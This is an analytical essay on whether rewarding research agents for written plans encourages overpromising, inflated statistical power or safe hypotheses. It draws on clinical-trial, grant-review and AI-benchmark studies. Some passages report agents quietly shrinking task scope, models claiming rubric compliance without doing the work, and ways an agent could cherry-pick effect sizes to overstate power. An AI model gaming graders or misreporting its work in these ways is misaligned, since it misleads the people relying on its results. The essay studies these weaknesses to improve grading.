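The closest recent evidence comes from *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), which gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven recent papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. Other agents then tried all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and completed 397 on the first attempt.

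Such a high rate suggests that current models can write plans that run, at least when the experiments are small. The agents that ran the experiments had one GPU for at most 45 minutes, and the median experiment took 12 minutes to implement. The models could also read the code behind each paper, so they had to guess less about which data and tools existed.

Some experiments ran as planned but were still not worthwhile. A panel of three language models judged the finished experiments, and two of the three had also checked the proposals against earlier work. Only 194 of the 415 experiments counted as sound, valuable and new. Even some sound experiments left their question open. The evidence was informative in 74% of GPT-6.1 Sol's sound experiments, but in only 38% of those by the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

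The models were not very good at predicting which of their plans would turn out best. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment the panel valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. The panel consisted of three language models, two of which were also among the models under study. Kanke did not compare reviewers' scores before and after execution, so the results don't show whether the gap that Si and colleagues measured has closed.

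In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to compare AI proposals with papers published in 2026, without telling them which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation, 12 lower on feasibility and 20 lower on expected success. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. The study included only 16 proposals from each model, so the result for any one model is rough.

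These reviewers were more sceptical of AI proposals than those in the earlier study, perhaps because the form asked them directly whether the idea would succeed. But the comparison put the AI proposals at a disadvantage. The researchers behind the papers had presumably already dropped or repaired ideas that did not work, and the reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so the source was not well hidden. Most of the models were also small, and nobody carried out the proposals.

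Repeating the original experiment with agents in place of the 43 researchers would be much cheaper, but a bad result could then be the fault of the agent that did the work rather than the plan. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, human researchers supplied the questions, then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested agents on follow-up studies to 15 papers from US national laboratories, using directions suggested by the papers' authors. The agents' submissions were incomplete and unreliable, partly because the agents checked their work too leniently and reduced the scope of the task on their own initiative. If an agent quietly scales down an impossible study until it can be done, it also hides that the original plan was impossible.

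### Promises in grant proposals

Human researchers also promise things they cannot be sure of delivering. Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021), in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, argue that funders leave them little choice. Most applications require a detailed timeline with expected milestones, results and uses. But research is hard to predict, and a shortage of qualified staff or a dispute within the team can derail even a safe project. An applicant who admitted this would leave a mandatory part of the form incomplete, so even applicants who are not inclined to exaggerate have to make claims they cannot justify.

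This argument is based on how the system works, and its authors concede that hardly anyone has studied how common most of these practices are. Three of them later worked on a survey with the main research funder in Flanders, which Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023) report in *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*. Of the 496 people who answered as both applicants and reviewers, more than 60% said they regularly engaged in at least one questionable practice, and 12% reported none. The list covered many kinds of behaviour, such as citing likely reviewers to please them, so these figures don't measure how common overpromising is. People who reported more of these practices did not report winning more grants, which is some evidence that the practices don't help applicants win them.

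There is only weak evidence that reviewers can pick out the best projects. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies have found either no relationship or a weak one between a proposal's rank and its later publications and citations, though citations are a crude measure of worth. Reviewers may be able to separate good proposals from flawed ones, but they struggle to distinguish between the best. This is a concern for training on plan scores, because the reward depends on comparing several plans that the same model wrote for the same goal, and those plans may often differ by less than a reviewer can reliably detect.

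### Trials that cannot find their participants

Clinical trials offer a more concrete test, because the protocol states how many people the researchers will enrol and anyone can later check whether they did. *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment* cites a review of 379 trials published in the journals library of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research between 1997 and 2020. Of those trials, 37% missed their target sample size, and 20% had to lower the target along the way. Two earlier reviews of publicly funded British trials found failure rates of 44% and 69%.

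Many approved trials never finish. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* followed 347 trials that ethics committees in four countries had approved in 2016. Researchers stopped 31.1% of them early, mostly because of poor recruitment. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* found that too few participants was the most common reason, accounting for 43% of 2,202 discontinued trials.

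A recruitment target depends on several guesses, such as how many eligible people the clinics will see and how many will agree to take part. *Participant recruitment and retention in randomised controlled trials of melanoma surveillance* describes a trial that planned to enrol 900 close relatives of people with melanoma, assuming four relatives per patient. The actual average was 2.6, and the trial enrolled 280. The review attributes the shortfall to the wrong assumption, but that alone would have cut the total only to about 585, so something else must have gone wrong too. Someone reviewing the plan could have questioned the figure of four, but would have needed data on these families to show that it was wrong.

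These failures show how hard it is to judge a trial's feasibility from its protocol, even for the people who will run the trial. They don't prove gaming, since most of them could have come from honest optimism.

### What a reader of the plan can see

A grader that reads only the plan can in principle find flaws within the text, but it needs outside information to find mismatches between the plan and the world.

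| Flaw | What would reveal it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control or weak comparison | Careful reading | An AI idea compared only with the simplest methods |
| Vague procedure | Careful reading | A trial protocol that does not say where it will recruit |
| Data that do not exist or lack a needed field | Looking up the dataset | The missing set of ethical dilemmas |
| Step that the chosen tools cannot perform | Technical knowledge or a quick trial | Monte Carlo dropout on a model with no internal access |
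| Excessive cost | Pricing each step | Ratings by native speakers and cultural experts |
| False assumption about participants | A pilot, or the study itself | Four relatives per melanoma patient |

Flaws that are visible in a written protocol can still be common. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a standard checklist for trial protocols, cites reviews of two sets of protocols from 2016. Fewer than 44% of the protocols reported where the researchers would recruit, whom they would recruit or how quickly they expected to do it. A rubric could easily include these items, and training on it would probably teach a model to supply them.

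Adding details to a plan does not make them true. A model can satisfy a criterion about recruitment by naming a hospital and stating that it will recruit 20 patients a month, without any information about the hospital. The plan then looks less vague, but the recruitment figure has no basis, and the grader cannot see that from the text.

Extra detail can also make a plan more fragile. Suppose a plan depends on ten datasets, tools and assumptions, and each has an independent 95% chance of being usable as described. The chance that all ten are usable is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With twenty, it falls to 36%. In real projects, one unusable item need not stop the work, because researchers can find substitutes, as the participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues did. But a grader that rewards each specific detail without checking it still gives the more detailed plan a higher score.

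Giving the grader a search tool would help it catch datasets that do not exist, but it would not catch every problem. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewrites that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and access to retrieved literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but finding out would require an execution audit, which means carrying out a sample of plans and comparing the actual results with the promised ones.

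## Do proposers overstate the statistical power of their designs?

A reader who has only the plan usually cannot tell whether the predicted effect is realistic, and clinical researchers tend to predict effects that are too large, which overstates power. In a recent study of trial protocols, the assumed effect was larger than the one later observed in 80% of trials, and ethics review did little to change this. Graders have given language models full marks for stating that an incomplete answer was complete, so a research agent's unsupported claim of adequate power might also score well. No study seems to have tested whether training agents on plan scores makes them overstate power.

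### How the assumed effect sets the sample size

A study with 80% statistical power will miss a real effect of the stated size one time in five. For a comparison of averages between two groups of equal size, the standard formula is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants in each group, and $d$ is the target effect size, the expected difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals). $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false positive, usually 5%, and $\beta$ is the accepted risk of missing a real effect. The $z$ terms are the matching cut-off points on a normal curve. With $\alpha$ at 5% and power at 80%, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula reduces to about $15.7/d^2$.

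A proposer who expects an effect of 0.60 needs 44 people per group for 80% power. If the true effect is 0.43, a study of that size has only about 52% power, and reaching 80% would take 85 people per group, nearly twice as many.

The expected benefit affects the required sample size more than the power or significance level does. *Delta inflation* (Aberegg, Richards and O'Brien, 2010) gives the example of a trial in which half of the untreated patients die and the treatment is expected to cut deaths by 10 percentage points. With 90% power, the trial needs 1,076 patients. That number falls to 816 if power is lowered to 80%, to 884 if the accepted risk of a false positive is doubled, or to 480 if the expected benefit is raised to 15 points. Reviewers would notice an unusual power or significance level, because convention fixes both, but no convention fixes the expected benefit.

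The proposer also has to supply the effect size that the study is supposed to find. Norman, Monteiro and Salama (2012), in *Sample size calculations*, imagine a statistician asking how much a treatment will affect blood pressure. They write that the most reasonable answer is "How do I know? That's why I'm doing the study."

This makes it tempting to start from the other end. Aberegg and colleagues say that investigators often estimate how many patients they can afford to enrol, and then calculate the effect that this number could detect:

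$$d=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\sqrt{2/n}$$

A proposer can start with a sample of 30 people per group and calculate the effect size it could detect, which is 0.72. The proposal then states that the expected effect is 0.72 and that the study therefore needs 30 people per group. The arithmetic is correct, and readers can't tell from the text which number came first. Kenneth Schulz and David Grimes called this the "sample size samba" in *The Lancet* in 2005. According to Aberegg and colleagues, some investigators even raise the expected effect halfway through a trial because enrolment is falling short.

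Proposers can reasonably start with a fixed sample size and calculate the smallest effect it could detect, if they say that they did so. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026), which compares language models by having them play games, calculates the smallest true difference in skill that it could detect with a given number of repeated runs, so readers know what the study could miss. That number is misleading if a proposer presents it as the difference they expect to find.

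### Expected and observed effects in clinical trials

Aberegg and colleagues examined 38 trials of treatments for critically ill adults, published in five leading medical journals between 1999 and 2009. On average, investigators predicted that the treatment would reduce deaths by 10.1 percentage points, but the observed reduction was 1.4 points. The observed reduction matched or exceeded the prediction in only two trials, and investigators gave any justification for their prediction in only five. Aberegg and colleagues called this bias "delta inflation", after the usual symbol for the expected difference.

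These trials had already been published, so they do not show what happened when someone reviewed the plan. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers, 2025) used the protocols of 50 two-group trials that a Dutch ethics committee had approved between 2015 and 2018. It converted the target effects to a common scale and compared them with the results. The median target was 0.60 and the median observed effect was 0.43. The target exceeded the observed effect in 40 of the 50 trials. If the targets had been unbiased forecasts, we would expect this in about 25.

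The committee had reviewed the sample size as part of its job, and two of its members at the time were methodologists. It commented on the calculation in nine trials, mostly to point out errors or missing information, and made only three requests for a justification of the assumptions. The calculation changed in seven trials during the review, but the change brought the target meaningfully closer to the eventual result in only one. In that trial, the committee had spotted an error, and correcting it lowered the target from 0.81 to 0.70 and increased the sample by half. The observed effect was 0.58.

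Half the protocols left out information needed to repeat the calculation, and 23 did not explain where the target effect came from. These gaps were also common in protocols on which the committee did not comment. Jansen and colleagues suggest that reviewers find it hard to judge whether an effect is plausible, because this requires knowledge of the treatment and the disease as well as statistics.

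The study covers one committee and a small number of trials, and each observed effect is an uncertain estimate. The optimism could well be greater than the study found, because the researchers had to leave out 31 trials with no available results for the main outcome, and disappointing results usually take longer to appear. Three earlier studies that Jansen and colleagues cite found overestimates in 82%, 83% and 90% of trials.

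### Innocent explanations

None of this proves that investigators chose their targets to fit a budget. Many of the treatments may not work, and any positive target for an ineffective treatment is too high. In 17 of the 38 critical care trials, more patients died on the treatment than on the comparator. Aberegg and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this explanation.

However, most of those trials could not show that the treatment was useless either. In 26 of them, the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) excluded the predicted benefit. But in 31, it included a reduction of 3 points, the smallest benefit that any of the trials was designed to detect. A trial with 1,076 patients, designed to detect a 10-point reduction, has about a one in six chance of detecting a 3-point reduction. A doctor who reads only that the trial had 90% power and found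 no benefit may abandon a treatment that saves lives.

Investigators may also have believed their own predictions. People who spend years developing a treatment are likely to think well of it, and published research can raise their expectations further, even when nobody cheats. Suppose the true effect is 0.43 and many teams run studies with 44 people per group. Roughly half of these studies will reach significance, and the average effect in those will be about 0.59. If journals publish only the significant studies, a careful proposer who averages the literature will expect an effect very close to 0.60, run another study with 44 people per group, and have about a 52% chance of reaching significance.

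Aberegg and colleagues doubt that published estimates explain much of the inflation in the trials they studied, because so few investigators cited any. This evidence is not conclusive, since a team can read a paper without citing it. Literature reviews were the most common stated basis for a target in Jansen and colleagues' sample, but only 10 of the 50 protocols relied on them alone, and a few more combined literature with other sources. The trials that relied on pilot data showed little or no overestimation, though these groups were small and probably differed in other ways, such as who paid for the trial.

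Investigators may instead have set their targets at the smallest benefit that would change how doctors treat patients, without predicting that the treatment would achieve it. Failing to find a benefit that large would then be a useful result. But few of the Dutch protocols justified their targets in this way. The critical care trials all had death as their main outcome, yet their targets varied widely. Aberegg and colleagues take this as evidence that investigators were not using a shared idea of how large a benefit mattered.

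A study with a stated power of 80% and an actual power of 52% is worth less to the person using the plan than its score suggests, whether the proposer was too optimistic or overstated the power deliberately. Motive matters even less in training, which will make plans that assume larger effects more common if they get higher scores, even without any intent to deceive.

Plans that assume inflated effects could plausibly score higher. A larger assumed effect lets the proposer claim 80% power with fewer participants, so the study looks both rigorous and cheap. The guidelines that Goel and colleagues gave their grader covered both qualities, so the same assumption could raise a plan's score on each.

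### What reviewers can ask for

Requiring more power helps honest proposers who are too optimistic, but a proposer can get around the requirement by raising the target effect. Journals that publish Registered Reports often require 90% power or more instead of the usual 80%. For a target effect of 0.60, 90% power takes 59 people per group, which would give about 65% power if the true effect were 0.43. A proposer who can afford only 44 people per group can still reach 90% by raising the target from 0.60 to 0.70.

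A proposer can also promise more participants than the study will recruit. The James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials* links funders' requirements for sample size estimates to unrealistic optimism about how many participants researchers will recruit. It also cites warnings that the power calculation can become a ritual.

Reviewers can instead ask for the smallest effect size of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would matter for practice or theory. This replaces a forecast with a judgement about importance, which reviewers can debate before anyone has data. If an effect of 0.43 would matter, the study needs 85 people per group, however confident the proposer is of finding 0.60. The proposer can still justify a smaller sample by claiming that no effect below 0.60 is worth knowing about.

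When a target comes from earlier studies, reviewers can ask for a correction for publication bias. In the example above, this would reduce the published average of 0.59 to something nearer 0.43. The right correction depends on how many unsuccessful studies went unpublished, which is hard to know. A cruder option is to use the low end of the published estimates. Aberegg and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the sample size to allow for inflated predictions, as trials already do for patients who drop out. A fixed buffer would probably work less well once proposers learned to compensate for it.

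The remedy that leaves the least room for gaming is to stop asking proposers for a prediction. Norman and colleagues argue that sample size calculations are no more accurate than estimates from historical data, and propose "one size fits all" sample sizes for different study designs. Some studies would be too large and others too small, but an automated grader could compare the planned sample with the standard one without judging the proposer's optimism. That makes the idea more attractive for research agents than it may be for human trials.

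### How an agent could overstate power

An agent can choose a convenient effect, as a human can, but it can search for one much faster. Suppose the true effect is 0.43 and five earlier studies, each with 44 people per group, have estimated it. Their estimates will differ by chance, and the largest will be about 0.68 on average. An agent that cites only the study with the largest estimate has invented nothing, and a grader that checks the citation will find it accurate.

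An agent might also run a pilot study in which a language model simulates the participants. This is cheap, but the simulated effects can be too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that language models tend to overestimate behavioural effects, which has led to proposals to use simulations mainly for ranking interventions. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) simulated an experiment on judging the accuracy of political headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

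Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared simulated responses with those of 59,508 participants in 62 countries and found that the realism of the responses was only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimated effects. Choosing models and prompts for greater realism could make the estimates worse.

Simulated participants also tend to vary too little. The effect size is a difference divided by the spread between individuals, so halving the spread doubles the effect size and cuts the required sample to a quarter. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites work in which putting such data into a standard power formula gave a sample size that was far too small.

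The table below gives the consequences if the true effect is 0.43. Every plan in it can claim 80% power.

| Where the assumed effect comes from | Assumed effect | Participants per group | Actual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true effect | 0.43 | 85 | 80% |
| The median target in the Dutch protocols | 0.60 | 44 | 52% |
| The largest of five earlier studies | 0.68 | 34 | 43% |
| Simulated participants with half the real spread | 0.86 | 22 | 30% |

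In machine learning, the equivalent of a participant is often a training run. Two runs of the same method can give different results because of the random seed, which sets chance elements such as the model's starting weights. Suppose accuracy typically varies by 1 percentage point between runs. By the formula above, which somewhat overstates power for such small samples, five runs per method give 80% power to detect an improvement of about 1.8 points. If the plan assumes a variation of half a point, the same five runs appear to give 80% power to detect an improvement of 0.9 points. A grader can't check the assumed variation from the text, and an agent that has run the method only once has no basis for estimating it.

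Agents often ignore statistical power altogether. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes underpowered designs, single-seed results and comparisons without any estimate of variation as widespread in these systems' studies, and lists power analysis among the steps that current systems most often omit. The survey did not count how many systems do this, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than that it is common. Human researchers in the field have similar habits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work that found underpowered comparisons and exaggerated effects on GLUE, a well-known set of language tests.

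An agent that leaves out a power analysis has not overstated its design's power. But if a rubric starts to reward power analyses, training would push the agent to include one, and the easiest way to do that is to choose assumptions that make the planned number of runs look sufficient.

### What tests of power analysis have measured

Language models can do the arithmetic reasonably well. In *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, Sebo and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 24 standard problems that contained all the necessary information. Most answers were within 5% of the correct sample size. Both models erred towards samples that were too small. In the first round, GPT-4 went too low on 16 problems and too high on four. Many of these errors were of only one person per group, which could come from using a simplified formula like the one above. Errors this small matter much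 less than a bad guess about the effect.

More complicated designs led to more errors. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, ChatGPT calculated the sample size for a trial that measured survival time. Its answers varied considerably between sessions, and in every session it initially ignored how the trial divided patients between the groups. After the researchers pointed this out, its answers ranged from 311 to 350, compared with 334 from standard software.

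Linking a language model to statistical software helps people calculate sample sizes correctly. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, randomly assigned 36 people to calculate sample sizes with a tool called PowerGPT or with textbooks, ordinary software and web searches. Those with PowerGPT got 94.1% of their completed calculations right, compared with 55.4% in the other group. If a user cannot name an effect size, PowerGPT can suggest one. The suggestion could be too optimistic, but the trial did not test for this because it measured only whether people reached an agreed correct answer.

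All three studies tested calculation, and none gave a model a reason to prefer a larger effect. Benchmarks for whole plans do not obviously address this either. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) has models write experimental plans, which a language model scores against real designs. Its required format covers datasets, comparison methods, measures, several kinds of experiment and implementation settings, but has no separate part for power. The training experiments on research plans described earlier also did not report how the assumed effects or claimed power changed.

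### Credit for saying that the work is done

An agent may not need a power calculation if the grader accepts the statement that the study has adequate power. There is direct evidence that graders can make this kind of mistake, though from scientific questions rather than research plans. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer such questions, using a rubric score from the language model Qwen3-32B as the reward.

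They compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. In one, the model imitated complete answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own answers while the larger model guided its choice of each word. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on the rubric score.

The model that had started by imitating answers increasingly described good answers instead of writing them. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was present and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave this response full marks and gave 0.648 to the other model, which wrote out formulas.

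To see how much credit came from such claims, the researchers searched the answers for phrases about correctness or the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the search flagged 75.2% of answers from the imitation-trained model and 1.7% from the other model. The same grader then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content. Another check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

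| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Nearly all of the fall happened when the grader marked the answers again, which lowered the score to 0.422. Checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. So the grader could recognise most of the empty claims once it had to look for evidence. The small change for the other model is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers regraded only the few answers that the search had flagged.

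In another run, the researchers asked the larger model only for a complete answer based on the rubric, without telling it to maximise its score. The model that imitated these answers still learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and discuss performance, and received 30 points out of 30. Regrading the answers from this run lowered their average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

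The problem varied in severity. In the final comparison on held-out questions, a different grader checked every answer for supporting text, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had started with imitation still scored 0.815, against 0.829 for the alternative. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers already contained some claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. A model trained without such claims might take longer to start producing them.

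The same trick is easy to use in a research plan, because "The study has adequate power to detect a meaningful effect" sounds normal in a protocol, whereas a physics answer that praises its own length looks strange. A grader that had to quote its evidence would find no sample size, effect size or significance level to support the claim, and could refuse the credit.

The agent could then add that 44 people per group give 80% power to detect an effect of 0.60. The grader can quote this statement and a simple program can confirm the arithmetic, but the effect of 0.60 is an assumption. If the rubric also asks for a source, the agent can cite the most favourable earlier study. To catch that, the grader would have to find the less favourable studies, or someone would have to compare the claimed effects with the effects later observed across many plans.

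## Does scoring plans favour safe or trivial hypotheses?

A study can have all the statistical power its proposer claims and still test something nobody doubted. Reviewing plans discourages ambitious studies of claims that the proposer believes but reviewers think are false. It does not by itself favour trivial claims, because reviewers who ask how much they would learn give low scores to studies with predictable results. Trivial claims do well when the score also rewards likely success. Agents can turn to safe ideas under other rewards too, and the clearest example is a model whose reward was based on experimental results.

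### Three meanings of "safe"

People call a research idea safe for at least three reasons. One is that the claim is likely to be true, as in a study of whether regular exercise improves fitness. Another is that the study is easy to carry out, such as a short online survey, even if nobody can predict the answer. A third is that the idea resembles work reviewers already like, such as a small variation on a popular method.

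An idea can be safe in one of these ways and risky in another. A mission to confirm that a barren crater on Mars contains no life would be very hard to carry out, but its hypothesis would probably be true. A one-day computer experiment can test a claim that most of the field thinks is absurd.

Different parts of a plan's score favour different kinds of safe plan. Points for likely success favour claims that are probably true, and points for feasibility favour studies that are easy to run. A reviewer's general impression may favour familiar ideas, but *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* bases a third of its score on distance from prior work, which should favour less familiar ones.

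### Review before and after the results

*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how peer review affects which questions scientists choose. In the model, a study is valuable if it changes what people believe. Before a study is run, its estimated value is the average change in belief across its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

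Whether scoring plans favours safe or trivial hypotheses depends on whose beliefs are used to predict the outcome. A scientist who wants to publish predicts the outcome from her own beliefs and uses her colleagues' beliefs to estimate how much it would surprise them. If she knows something they don't, she can look for a result she expects but they don't. Reviewers of a proposal have no result to look at, so they predict the outcome from their own beliefs, and her private knowledge doesn't affect their score.

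A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose a study will settle whether a claim is true. The field gives the claim a probability $p$, and the person judging the study gives it a probability $q$. If the claim is true, the field's belief rises from $p$ to 1, a change of $1-p$. If it is false, the belief falls to 0, a change of $p$. The judge therefore expects the field's belief to move by

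$$q(1-p)+(1-q)p$$

| Claim | Field's probability | Proposer's probability | Change the proposer expects | Change reviewers expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Open question | 0.50 | Any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nearly certain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

The proposer thinks the field would learn the most from the contrarian study, but reviewers expect it to learn nearly three times as much from the open question. If she needs their approval, she should propose the open question.

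Gross and Bergstrom square the changes in belief in their own numerical example, which gives large shifts more weight and sharpens the conflict. The contrarian study is then worth 0.49 to the proposer and 0.09 to reviewers, while the open question is worth 0.25 to everyone.

Most studies do not settle a question completely, which limits how contrarian even a confident scientist will be. In the same numerical example, a typical result supporting a claim is about seven times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Such a result would move a field that gave the claim a 10% chance to about 45%, but a field that gave it 1% to only about 7%. People who consider a question settled tend to dismiss a surprising result as a fluke, so a scientist who wants to change minds will usually choose a different question.

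Reviewers also disagree, and their scores then depend on whose learning they consider. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a field in which 70% of researchers are sure that Mars has no life and 30% are equally sure that it does. Reviewers who care only about their own learning give no value to an experiment that could settle the question, because each expects to be proved right. Reviewers who consider the whole field expect the experiment to change the minds of everyone who disagrees with them, which is 30% of the field for the majority and 70% for the minority. The average value is then $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$.

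Simulations gave similar results. When reviewers considered what they themselves would learn, proposals shifted towards questions on which nearly everyone was undecided. Reviewers who considered what the whole field would learn instead drew proposals towards disputes between camps that could still be persuaded. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that panel discussions help because they show reviewers where their colleagues disagree. A developer could try something similar by having an automated grader estimate how much researchers on each side of a dispute would learn.

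Penalising contrarian claims is sometimes right. If the claim in the table has a 10% chance of being true, the reviewers' estimate of 0.18 is right and the proposer is overconfident. The score undervalues her proposal only when she has good reasons that the reviewers do not share or cannot see. Gross and Bergstrom take no position on whether the effect is good for science. They also assume that the questions are about equally important, and note that a credible treatment for COVID-19 might deserve a trial even if everyone thought it would probably fail.

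The same loss can occur when a research agent knows something its grader does not. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the grader was a frozen copy of the model in training, so both started with the same knowledge, although the plan writer could reason at length before answering. The problem would probably be worse if a developer used a weaker model to grade a stronger one.

### When trivial claims win

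The nearly certain claim scores only 0.095 in the table, so reviewers who want to learn something have no reason to choose it. That changes if they also reward the chance that the study will confirm its hypothesis. Suppose the proposer and reviewers agree on the probability $p$, and the score gives a weight $w$ to that probability and the rest to the expected change in belief:

$$S=(1-w)\,2p(1-p)+w\,p$$

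If $w$ is zero, the highest-scoring claim has a 50% chance of being true. If success and learning have equal weight, the highest-scoring claim has a 75% chance, and the nearly certain claim narrowly beats the open question, by 0.52 to 0.50. If success counts twice as much as learning, the highest score goes to a claim that is already certain, from which nobody would learn anything.

Reviewers who reward likely success may well favour trivial claims unintentionally. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reviewers scored proposals on expected effectiveness, among other criteria, and a small improvement to a proven method could easily score well on it. Asking for preliminary data can have a similar effect. Schweiger and colleagues cite a theoretical study which argued that grant applicants need promising early data to support their hypotheses, and that this might lead reviewers to prefer safer ideas.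 A hypothesis with good preliminary data is more likely to be true, so there is less left to learn from testing it.

Rewarding feasibility need not favour safe or trivial hypotheses, since an easy study can have an unpredictable result. A rubric could have separate questions on whether the researchers can complete the study and what the field would learn from each possible result. A proposer who is 95% certain of a hypothesis would then have to explain why the unlikely outcome would matter.

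### How conservative is grant review?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) provides the best experimental evidence. The team worked with a US medical school to redesign a grant competition for research on endocrine-related disease. Each of 142 researchers reviewed 15 proposals chosen at random from 150, without knowing who had written them, for 2,130 reviews in total. A proposal counted as novel if it combined subject keywords that earlier work had not combined. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) describes this type of measure.

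Scores rose with novelty at first but fell for the most novel proposals. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, probably because they noticed more of the faults. This expertise effect accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the effect of novelty was about as large. A proposal in a reviewer's own field is therefore not a safe choice, even if reviewers are wary of very unusual ideas.

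Random assignment makes the finding about expertise convincing, but Boudreau and colleagues could not vary a proposal's novelty while keeping the rest of it the same. They used several statistical checks to rule out other explanations, but accept that highly novel proposals may really be worse on average.

The European Commission established the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support high-risk, high-gain research. A second study, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022), examined whether the ERC chose applicants with a record of such work. According to a summary by Ke and colleagues, applicants who had published risky research were less likely to win funding, even if they had highly cited papers. Schweiger and colleagues write that most of the bias arose in the first stage of selection, when panel members saw only a CV and a brief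 project description.

This study measured the novelty of applicants' earlier publications rather than their proposals, so rejecting a conventional proposal from a scientist with novel publications would count as evidence of bias against risk. Novelty also differs from risk, and the 2025 journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, replaced "risky" with "novel" in its title.

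Winning a grant did little to encourage risk either. The study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022), reports no significant increase in risk-taking among senior grantees. Early-career grantees took more risks, but only compared with applicants who failed at the second stage.

A viewpoint article in Science|Business defends the ERC's panels by noting that ERC grantees' work is strongly overrepresented among the most highly cited publications and that some of it has won Nobel Prizes. But panels can choose good scientists on the whole and still be biased against novelty, and the winners' success doesn't show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

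Evidence from elsewhere mostly points to conservatism. Ke and colleagues cite a Swiss programme in which scientists with more novel work received lower ratings and fewer grants. In Japan, however, competitively funded projects produced more novel work on average than those paid for from general institutional funds. Competitive funding was associated with more novelty only among high-status researchers, and with less among junior, lower-status and female researchers. Schweiger and colleagues warn that the Japanese study was not designed to show cause and effect.

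Part of the conservatism may come from averaging reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments* argues that novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ratings, so averaging works against them. It also reports that biomedical researchers, when choosing between hypothetical projects, preferred those on which reviewers disagreed more. This preference was strongest among those with the most expertise on a proposal.

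Some funders act on this idea by giving each reviewer a golden ticket, the right to fund one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang selected a fixed number of these papers in different ways and compared their later citations. Papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic supporter, which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

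These were finished papers, so reviewers could see the results, and citations may undervalue unconventional work. Wang could also verify later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The study therefore doesn't settle whether averaging hides good plans, but it is a reason not to assume that a plan with one keen supporter is good and has been overlooked.

### Does a guaranteed reward encourage risk?

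There is also a good argument that judging plans should make researchers bolder. Suppose a scientist can choose between a study that will certainly produce one useful paper and another that has a 20% chance of producing six. The risky study produces more on average, at 1.2 papers, but four times out of five it would leave her with none. A funder with a hundred such projects would prefer everyone to take the risk, because it could then expect about 120 papers instead of 100.

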